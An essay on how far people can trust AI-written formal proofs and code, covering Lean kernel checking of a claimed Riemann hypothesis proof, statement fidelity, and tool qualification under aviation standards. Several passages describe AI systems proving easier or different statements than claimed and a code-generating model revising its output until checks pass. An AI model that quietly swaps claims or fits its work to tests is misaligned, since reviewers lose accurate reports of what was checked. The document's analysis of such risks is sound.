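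Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean that comes with a complete proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. In an earlier attempt, begun at the end of July, Breitner had Claude modify nanoda to justify every step of every run in a simple system based on set theory, much as a certifying algorithm supplies a witness with each answer. The modified program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, but it was too slow to be practical. Con-leche replaces those justifications with one proof about the program, and it can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

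The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In this model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. "False" corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of "False", the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

This argument assumes that the set theory itself is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent together with the axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Set theorists routinely work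 with much stronger assumptions. Bresolin and Mamino also show that Lean and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

Con-leche's proof does not cover the compiler that translates the program or the runtime, the supporting software the program uses while running. To reduce the risk from faults in either, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler or its arithmetic for large numbers is very unlikely to occur in Rust's too, so running both programs gives protection similar to Wheeler's second compiler. It does not protect against a flaw in the shared algorithm, for which people have to rely on the proof.

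Claude wrote both the proofs and con-leche, the program that checks them, but this circularity doesn't matter if the consistency proof is valid. The more serious circularity is that the official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, and con-leche was written because of bugs in that kernel.

This weakens the guarantee but does not make it worthless. Other kernels can also check the consistency proof. Even if the official kernel had wrongly accepted that proof, con-leche would accept a false theorem only if it had a bug of its own and the proof it was checking exploited that bug. People still have to read the statement of the consistency theorem to make sure it describes the program they are running.

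### The checking of the Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge's proof was the largest test of these tools so far. He released it only as code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean code on his Xena blog. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four within a day.

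Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Alpöge did not have to write a formal statement, because Mathlib already had one. It requires every complex number *s* at which the Riemann zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, excluding the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on and the point *s* = 1, where the function has no ordinary value. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that Alpöge's whole claim is in two of the 175,187 files. The rest contain only the argument, so someone who wants to know what the code proves can ignore them.

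His next question is whether the code compiles, which can be hard to find out. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all of Alpöge's files without errors on the day of the release. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that someone rebuilt the project in a sandbox without network access and got the same export file, byte for byte.

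A Lean file that compiles may not prove what it appears to prove. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny made seven tiny Lean files that all compile, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another calls 1 a prime number. The version of Lean also matters. Sutherland compiled Alpöge's proof with Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the bug that Trail of Bits found. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that two of 26 older files stopped compiling under later releases of Lean, though the files had not changed.

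The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. The 17 million lines of code could redefine a symbol so that the final theorem only looks like Mathlib's statement, or they could add an axiom that makes the proof easier. To rule out a changed meaning, members of the community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file. Sutherland listed the axioms behind the proof and found only Lean's three standard ones: the axiom of choice, a rule that statements which imply each other are equal, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal.

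Sonny's files show why people need both steps. Listing the axioms exposed two of the six flawed files, and rechecking with a kernel exposed one. The other three passed every automatic check, and only a person who read their definitions could find the flaws. For the Riemann proof, comparing the theorem with a statement that experts had already vetted served the same purpose.

Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Sutherland's page recorded these results at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

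| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| Lean's official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| con-leche, latest version, on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
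| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined, because they did not support one type definition in the proof |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof, meaning that they neither accepted nor rejected it. This is the safe outcome when a proof uses something a checker cannot handle. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities listed con-ron and the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. KIberblick reported on 22 November that no check had rejected the proof, but that some of Sutherland's own runs were still unfinished because the official kernel uses only one processor core.

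This gives good reason to believe that the proof does not depend on a kernel bug. However, there are fewer separate designs than checkers, because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely and con-ron is a translation of con-leche.

### What a person who accepts the proof is trusting

Someone who has neither read the code nor run a checker, and who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of these reports, is trusting that:

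- Mathlib's definition, together with the definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function on which it depends, expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis;
- ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent;
- at least one of the kernels, with the compiler and the computer that ran it, gave a correct verdict;
- the software exported Mathlib's statement accurately, and the tools that compared it with Alpöge's theorem and listed the axioms worked;
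- the people who ran the checks used the right files and reported the results honestly.

The list leaves out Alpöge, Claude, Anthropic, the 17 million lines of source code, and the parts of Lean that turned that code into proof terms.

Trusting that a theory is consistent is usually less than trusting that everything it proves is true. For the Riemann hypothesis, consistency is enough. Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly when

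σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln H

for every whole number n from 1 upwards, where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.83. If the hypothesis were false, some n would break the inequality, and a long enough calculation would confirm this. Set theory can reproduce any such calculation, so it would prove the hypothesis false as well as true, and would be inconsistent. KIberblick reports that Sutherland combined Alpöge's proof with a separate formalisation of this criterion and a similar one by Guy Robin, and that the resulting inequalities also passed all the checks. This is some further evidence that Mathlib's definition is right, since a faulty definition of the zeta function would probably not have led to them.

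A reader with a big enough computer can repeat the checks instead of relying on other people's reports. Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks, but he published the files and instructions for repeating them. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory for the proof and takes less than four minutes on 64 threads. The full set of checks needs about 100 gigabytes and much more time.

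Larger proofs will be harder to recheck. De Moura mentions an existing Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and he says the current way of running external kernels will not scale to that size. Until his team develops more compact export files and ways to recheck only what has changed, fewer people will be able to repeat the checks on the largest proofs, and the rest will have to trust someone else's result.

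## Whether the thing checked is the thing claimed

A proof can pass several kernels and still prove the wrong theorem. On the Xena blog, Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts the lines as well-formed, but the statement is false. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

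Someone would probably notice this mistake, because a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement. A misstatement that is true but too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the two lines had used positive numbers but also required n to be a multiple of 4. Fermat had an argument that proves that case, so an AI system could prove the statement without any of the mathematics that the full theorem needs, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

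Eigner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fidelity. One is statement fidelity, which an artefact has if it establishes the claim with the same objects, hypotheses and conclusion, including every quantitative detail. Anything the claim takes for granted must also hold, such as the existence of the things it names. The order of "for every" and "there is" must match too. "There is a program that sorts every pile of invoices" is a useful claim, but "for every pile of invoices there is a program that sorts it" is trivially true, since a program could just print the stored answer for that one pile.

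Argument fidelity also requires the artefact to reach the conclusion by the author's route. Statement fidelity is enough for checking whether a result is true, but checking whether the written proof is right requires both.

### What the Lean code in OpenAI's release proves

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with some Lean code, but the three it withdrew did not. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an online guide to part of the release. The guide puts a "Lean" badge on each family of papers that has a formalisation, but the badge doesn't show which theorem the code proves.

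Buzzard counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code proves something other than the paper's main theorem, which it does not even state. OpenAI never said that the code stated it. It seems to Buzzard that the company published while some of the formalisations were unfinished.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how badly behaved a shape is at a point. It is 1 where a curve is smooth and 2 where the curve crosses itself once. The conjecture is that multiplicity cannot go down when mathematicians extend the algebra at the point in a certain way. The paper claims to prove this with no restriction on dimension or on the kind of numbers involved. However, the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.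 Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement already, but it is not the full conjecture. If the code passes the other tests, a reader can rely on Corollary 5.4, but still depends on the written argument for the full conjecture, as readers of the three withdrawn papers did.

### Statements that need thousands of lines

Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Other famous results need definitions that Mathlib lacks, so someone has to write them and someone else should check them. When Buzzard wrote in November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code, even though it included no proof.

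The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of finite symmetry, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formally verified proof of the classification. The theorem's statement is in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, and the file containing it imports over 250,000 lines from that library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

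He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist.

But a successful proof doesn't protect against a definition that lets in too much. If one entry on the list were so loosely worded that every simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless. People can test for this by proving known facts from the definitions, such as that the smallest sporadic group has exactly 7,920 elements. They still have to read the definitions, but it is far more reasonable to ask them to read 5,600 lines than 250,000.

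In September 2025, a user in the Lean community's online chat asked the team behind Gauss, an AI system that writes formal proofs, how they made sure its Lean statements were correct. Auguste Poiroux answered that they had manually checked the critical ones (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

### A written proof and its translation

A formal proof can state a paper's theorem exactly and still provide no support for the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this first with a school-level example. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The wrong proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. The right factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². The model returned a Lean proof based on the right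 factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but the original proof is still wrong. A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts something has to depart from the original proof whenever that proof contains a mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with the Lean code published alongside it and found two mismatches. One is in a lemma about solving a simpler equation on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The lemma bounds m derivatives of the solution in terms of derivatives of the given function F. The bound claimed in the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

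The paper's argument for m + 4 is short. It splits F into waves and solves the equation for each wave.

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves of frequency k have a size of at most about 1/k^(m+4).
2. Solving the equation multiplies each wave by at most about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about k^m. This leaves 1/k³.
3. There are about k waves with frequencies near k, so their combined contribution is about 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is finite, which gives the bound.

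The written bound appears to be correct if the factor of k in the second step is correct, but Lean has not checked that bound. The Lean proof uses a more general lemma that needs one more derivative. This doesn't affect the final theorem, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order.

The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by a measure of how large the difference between the solutions is. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare. The written proof also cites a published theorem for one step, while the Lean proof uses a different argument that needs only an easier fact. A Lean proof can't cite a paper, so whoever writes it must either prove the cited theorem or avoid needing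 it. That may explain the change, and if so, other translated proofs will also tend to differ from their originals where the originals rely on published results.

These mismatches concern the argument and intermediate results. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Readers still need to check exactly what the theorem says. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a fluid flow that starts from rest and whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays bounded. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the construction needs an external force, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem allows. But someone who reports that a fluid left to itself can behave this way claims more than the theorem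 proves, and checking the proof in Lean would not reveal that mistake.

Whether someone can safely rely on the work therefore depends on which part they use. A mathematician who needs the final theorem can rely on the formal version. One who borrows the m + 4 estimate for another paper is relying on the written argument and should check it, which takes a few minutes. People who read the paper to learn its methods rely on much more of the written argument, and checking every lemma in a paper of more than 100 pages would take much longer.

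### How far the undecidability result reaches

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook that takes an equation from a long list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if such an n exists. For the equation x + y = n, no such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution.

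Lean accepts a natural-looking translation anyway. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the translation sets n to 0 and r to 1. Lean then confirms the formula for a number that the textbook never defined.

They prove that no program can decide, for every equation with at least nine unknowns besides n, whether the required n exists. Even a program with a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop) would fail. They make the problem harder without limit by adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition.

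The proof is valid, but it relies on strong assumptions. The translator must answer for every text, either with a faithful translation or with a report that none is possible. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may also answer "undecided", an outcome that Eigner and colleagues allow for.

Another debatable premise is that nobody can faithfully translate a sentence about a number that doesn't exist. A translator can put "the treasure in the cellar is gold" into French without checking whether there is any treasure. In Lean, a system could write "if such an n exists, then …" and point out the added condition to the reader. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably reply that the textbook contains no such "if", but a reader who can see the condition won't be misled by it.

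The theorem also applies to people, who can't decide whether arbitrary equations have solutions either. Eigner and colleagues conclude partly from it that a human has to stay involved, but a better reason to involve the author is that the author can say which of two meanings they intended.

The hard part of checking the Navier–Stokes proof was finding the right two passages. Once someone had found them, comparing m + 4 with m + 5 was enough, so undecidability was not the trouble here either. Bastounis and colleagues report that checking by hand took a great deal of time, though GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in a little over three minutes once they told it which estimates worried them.

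### An audit for fidelity

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for finding such mismatches. It freezes the list of claims in the author's own words before any tool runs, so that an AI system can't quietly swap a claim for an easier one. Each tool works from the frozen wording rather than from another tool's code, because otherwise one misreading could spread to all of them.

The worked example includes the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded, so the procedure split it into an exact version and a rounded one. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one. MATLAB, a program for numerical and symbolic computing, could not settle either version. The claim's author then has to say which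 version they meant.

After the tools have run, an auditor, which may be another AI system, compares each artefact with its claim. Fermat's Last Theorem can illustrate two of its methods. Literal back-translation turns the formal statement into a plain sentence. Buzzard's two lines would become "for all whole numbers a, b, c from 0 upwards …", which makes it easy to see that 0 is included. A perturbation test changes one detail and runs the check again. If "n at least 3" is changed to "n at least 2", a proof of the theorem should stop working, because 3² + 4² = 5². If it still works, the code is not proving Fermat's theorem.

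A person approves the claims beforehand, reviews how the tools interpreted any ambiguous wording, rules on each mismatch the audit finds, and accepts or rejects the final verdicts.

None of this guarantees that the thing checked is the thing claimed. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a back-translation can itself be unfaithful. A perturbation test finds a problem only if someone thinks to change the right detail. In the present version, one AI model writes both the code for every tool and the back-translations, so it can make the same misreading each time. Eigner and colleagues admit that such an error would look clean, and that only a human who knew what was meant would notice it. For a manuscript that an AI system wrote from a single prompt, there may be no such human. Eigner and colleagues also haven't measured how many mismatches the audit catches, and they did not run the full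 audit on their own example.

### The unproved parts of proved programs

Verified software has the same gap. A theorem about a program describes what the program does if its surroundings, including the operating system, network and processor, behave in a certain way. The proof usually assumes that they do.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) whose designers had proved them correct. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

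| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the proved part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no mistakes in the proved protocols, which designers of distributed systems have often got wrong. But some of the proofs relied on assumptions that the real programs did not meet. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a network that neither lost nor duplicated messages, while the program sent its messages by a method that allows both.

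seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a formal proof that its C code meets its specification. Its developers publish a list of what the proof assumes. The hardware must work as its manual describes. The start-up code and a few hundred lines written directly for the processor must be correct. Devices that can write to memory on their own must be either trusted or restrained. The developers also warn that the proof does not rule out leaks of information through timing. For some processors, they have used translation validation so that the proof no longer has to assume the compiler is correct. Anyone who builds on seL4 can ask whether their own machine satisfies the remaining assumptions, which makes the list nearly as valuable to them as the proof.

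AI-written programs with proofs have had similar weaknesses. lean-zip is a compression library that AI agents wrote in Lean, with a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. In spring 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent test the library on large amounts of malformed input. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it did find two bugs outside it. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. If a small file listed an enormous size for its contents, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

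The theorem about lean-zip is also weaker than it may sound. A "compressor" that copied every file unchanged would satisfy it. Users need other evidence that lean-zip makes files smaller and that other programs can open the compressed files.

### Specifications that AI systems write

If an AI system writes the specification as well as the program and the proof, perhaps no person has decided what the program should do. A weak specification also makes the program easier to write and the proof easier to find. For example, every program satisfies a specification that applies only when the input list is both empty and non-empty, and a proof assistant will accept a one-line proof of this.

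Ye and colleagues' 2025 benchmark Verina measures how well models write specifications for 189 programming tasks in Lean. A good specification allows the right outputs and excludes the wrong ones. The best model's specifications did both for only about half of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones probably fail less often. But the tests tried only a limited number of wrong outputs, so they may have missed some weak specifications.

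A larger attempt in spring 2026 also went badly. Researchers at Meta announced that AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the Lean matched the textbooks. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the project reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked through that book and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved about 60% of the material, which was exactly the part Mathlib already contained. These were comments in a discussion among Lean users, not a systematic survey of all 26 books, but they are hard to reconcile with the figures Meta announced.

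Lean had accepted the code in these books, and other AI systems had approved its meaning. Mathematicians who knew the subjects found the errors by reading the statements. This was feasible because textbook statements are mostly short and familiar. The specification of a large program may be long and unfamiliar, and its readers have no textbook to compare it with.

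## Approving the tool instead of checking its output

Companies that write aircraft software use other programs to produce and check much of it, and their engineers can't redo all of that work by hand. Safety standards address this with tool qualification, in which engineers examine a tool for one stated use so that they can rely on its output without checking it.

DO-178C is the main software standard in civil aviation, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tools. The industry bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, wrote them together. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them as one way to meet its rules, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

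DO-178C lists objectives that developers must meet, such as showing that the source code satisfies its requirements. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies, gives the compiler as an example of a tool that usually doesn't need qualification. A compiler can introduce errors, but engineers check its output when they test the compiled program.

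Engineers qualify a tool for one specific system (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*). Another project has to qualify the tool again, although it can reuse much of the evidence.

### Criteria and levels

The amount of evidence depends partly on what a mistake in the tool could do. DO-178C has three criteria for this.

- Criterion 1 applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so that the tool could insert an error. An example is a code generator that turns design diagrams into source code.
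- Criterion 2 applies to a checking tool that could miss an error, if engineers also use its results to justify dropping or reducing some other step.
- Criterion 3 applies to a tool that could miss an error but whose results replace only the check it performs.

An analysis program that looks for possible divisions by zero falls under criterion 3 if its results only replace a reviewer's search for such divisions. If the engineers also drop some tests because of those results, the same program falls under criterion 2.

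The evidence also depends on the software level, which runs from A to D according to the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL).

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
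| C | Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-5 is the easiest level to reach. It has 14 objectives, and most tools that need qualification fall under it. Engineers can meet it without knowing how the tool was built. They write down what they need the tool to do, install it where they will use it, test that it meets those needs, and consider whether any of its known faults matter.

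At TQL-4, the evidence must include requirements that describe every function of the tool, some detail about its design, and verification that it meets those requirements. The stricter levels add requirements for testing the tool's own code. At TQL-3 the tests must run every statement, and at TQL-2 they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At TQL-1 they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. TQL-1 has 76 objectives. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, describes the work at the strictest levels as close to what level A flight software requires.

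### Cars and industrial equipment

The standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, gives more weight to whether later steps would catch a tool's mistakes. Engineers first decide the tool's impact, meaning whether a fault in it could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If it could, they estimate how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect that error. This gives one of three tool confidence levels:

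- TCL1, if the tool has no such impact or the engineers are highly confident that its errors would come to light;
- TCL2, if their confidence is medium;
- TCL3, in all other cases.

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For the other levels, the standard accepts four methods: evidence from past use, evaluation of the tool's development process, tests of the tool, and development to a safety standard. For TCL3 tools used on the most dangerous functions, it recommends the last two more strongly.

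Pothon describes a provision in DO-330 that lets engineers qualify a checking tool at TQL-5, record how it performs, and later use that record to help raise it to TQL-4. TASKING, which sells compilers and test tools, therefore slightly overstates the rule in *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026) when it says that civil aviation permits only the verification of the tool itself.

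IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, classifies tools by their effect on the final program. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to it. T2 tools, such as test programs, can fail to reveal a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program directly or indirectly. Engineers must assess how much they rely on T2 and T3 tools and how those tools could fail. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool meets its specification, or another way to control its failures.

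### A compiler with a proof

The strongest evidence engineers can have about a tool is a proof that covers every input. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, and largely proved it correct in Rocq. They proved that any compiled program it produces behaves as its C source allows, as long as the source does nothing the rules of C leave undefined, such as reading past the end of a list.

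*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) describes a demanding test of compiler reliability. The researchers built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran every version and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

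CompCert did so too, but in a part that the proof did not yet cover. One program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert treated −1 as a very large positive number and evaluated the comparison as false. The researchers found five similar bugs in the same unproved part, and Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of it.

Another problem came from the proof's specification of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of numbers in instructions. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits the processor provides. No wrong program resulted, because the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

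The researchers found bugs in the part of every other compiler that rearranges code to make it faster, but none in that part of CompCert. They tested a later version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and never found it producing wrong code. That is impressive evidence for the proof. Fonseca and colleagues later found the same kinds of problems as the two the researchers did find, in distributed systems that had been proved correct.

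Engineers have also qualified CompCert for use at the engine maker MTU, which used it to compile control software for emergency generators in nuclear power stations (Kästner et al., 2018). The proof was central to the case for qualification, but the engineers also tested the compiler and used translation validation to check the final steps, which the proof does not cover.

Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for a language model. To state one, someone would first have to define which programs correctly answer each request a user might make in English.

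### A language model that writes flight software

Suppose a company uses a language model to write level A code that limits how far an aircraft's rudder can move at high speed. Its engineers have already written and approved detailed requirements. They could use the model's code in three ways, and the rules treat each differently.

| What the engineers do | Level for the model | Level for the checker |
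|---|---|---|
| Review and test all the code as usual | None | No checker needed |
| Drop the review | TQL-1 | No checker used |
| Use a qualified checker for the review | None | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its results also justify dropping other steps |

**Reviewing and testing as usual** means people verify everything the model writes, so the model itself needs no qualification. The rules allow this today, but it saves only the work of writing the code. At the 100 lines an hour assumed in the first section, reviewing 50,000 lines would take 500 hours. The rules also depend on reviewers doing the job properly, which automation complacency makes less likely when the code nearly always looks right.

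**If the developer drops the review**, the model falls under criterion 1, since it could insert an error into the aircraft's software. That means TQL-1 for level A software and TQL-4 even for level D. Keeping the tests does not avoid this. Tests are usually enough for a compiler, but DO-178C has separate objectives for source code that running the program does not meet, such as tracing every piece of the code to a requirement.

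TQL-1 is feasible for a conventional code generator because the generator, unlike a language model, follows a fixed list of rules. For each kind of block in a design diagram, the requirements can specify the exact code the generator must produce, and testers can try every kind of block.

Measuring how much of the tool's code the tests exercise would not help much either. The program that runs a language model consists mostly of repeated matrix calculations, so a single request would execute a large part of it. The model's output depends on billions of learned numbers, and counting executed statements does not show whether those numbers lead to correct code.

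Engineers can leave the model unqualified and qualify a separate program that checks its code. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) analyses this arrangement for ordinary code generators. The checker can miss an error but can't insert one, so it needs TQL-5 at every software level if its results replace only the review of the source code. If the engineers also use its results to drop some of the tests, it needs TQL-4 at levels A and B.

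Qualifying the checker instead of the model is the practical way to reduce how much engineers must read. They can state what the checker must do, for example that it must reject any code that could command the rudder beyond its limit. At TQL-5 they need no information from the company that developed the checker, and they never need any from the company that developed the model. They can also switch to a better model without qualifying it. As with a proof assistant's kernel, they rely on a smaller program that people can examine instead of a large one that nobody can.

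### What the checker can't replace

A program that checks the rudder limit covers only a small part of a review. Pothon points out that the checker would also have to find code that breaks the planned design, fails to meet a requirement or does something nobody asked for. Writing the requirements for such a checker may be harder than writing the requirements for a code generator. Some properties, such as the longest time the code can take to run, are difficult to establish from the source code.

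According to Pothon, the approach has worked for simply structured output, such as configuration files and databases. For more complex source code, engineers generally need several tools together with some human review, and using an unqualified generator does not reduce the testing required. The same limits would presumably apply to a language model. In the rudder example, people would still read some of the code, but less of it.

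Proof tools could take over more of the review. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that such tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA, with encouragement from the FAA, commissioned a study of whether qualifying them was feasible.

The checker and the generator must also be independent enough not to share an error. Pothon lists separate development teams and different technical methods as ways to achieve this, and warns against shared libraries. If the same language model wrote the rudder code and the checker, it might misread a requirement in the same way both times. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool that helps build a checker at TQL-4 or above also needs qualification, unless somebody verifies the tool's output. A language model that wrote such a checker would therefore need qualification if nobody verified the code.

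Using a second language model as the reviewer would not get around the rules. Pothon thinks an unqualified checking tool earns no credit, so using several of them earns none either, though extra tools may still help find errors. This is his own analysis, because the Forum could not reach a consensus on pairs of tools.

A harder problem is that a language model can keep revising its output until it passes the checks. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, had a model write cruise-control software in C++. Their system compiled the code, checked it against coding rules and ran unit tests. If anything failed, the system sent the model information about the errors and asked for a new version. Code that passed went on to a driving simulation. They recommend hiding the details of failed unit tests from the model so that it does not simply fit its code to those tests.

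That precaution is sensible, but it does not remove the risk from repeated attempts. The DO-330 guidance that Pothon summarises covers shared errors and interference between tools, but not a generator that revises its output until the checker accepts it. A checker qualified at TQL-5 has passed tests of its stated functions, which is a much weaker guarantee than soundness. When the generator is a language model, engineers would be wise to limit the number of attempts, withhold some tests from the model, or use a sound checker where one exists.

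### What the standards assume about a tool

Qualification works for conventional tools because they usually have some properties that a language model may lack.

Approving a tool depends partly on its version staying fixed. Under DO-330, engineers can reuse an earlier qualification without further work only if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment have not changed. If the tool changes, they have to work out what to verify again. A company that offers a model over the internet may update it at any time. Engineers can avoid this by storing a copy of a model and running it themselves, but the stored model soon falls behind the best ones. Kirchner and Knoll chose a small model that could run locally, although their reason was data protection.

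A more serious difficulty is that qualification compares a tool with stated requirements, and no set of tests comes close to covering a requirement like "write correct code for any request." Qualification becomes more plausible if engineers narrow the task, for instance to filling in one kind of configuration table, but a conventional program could probably do the same job.

The tests also have to represent the tool's later work. A conventional code generator that translates one addition correctly will translate the next by the same rule, so testers can group similar inputs and try a few from each group. A language model might write correct code for one requirement and wrong code for another that differs only in its wording, so a thousand successes provide only statistical evidence about its later output.

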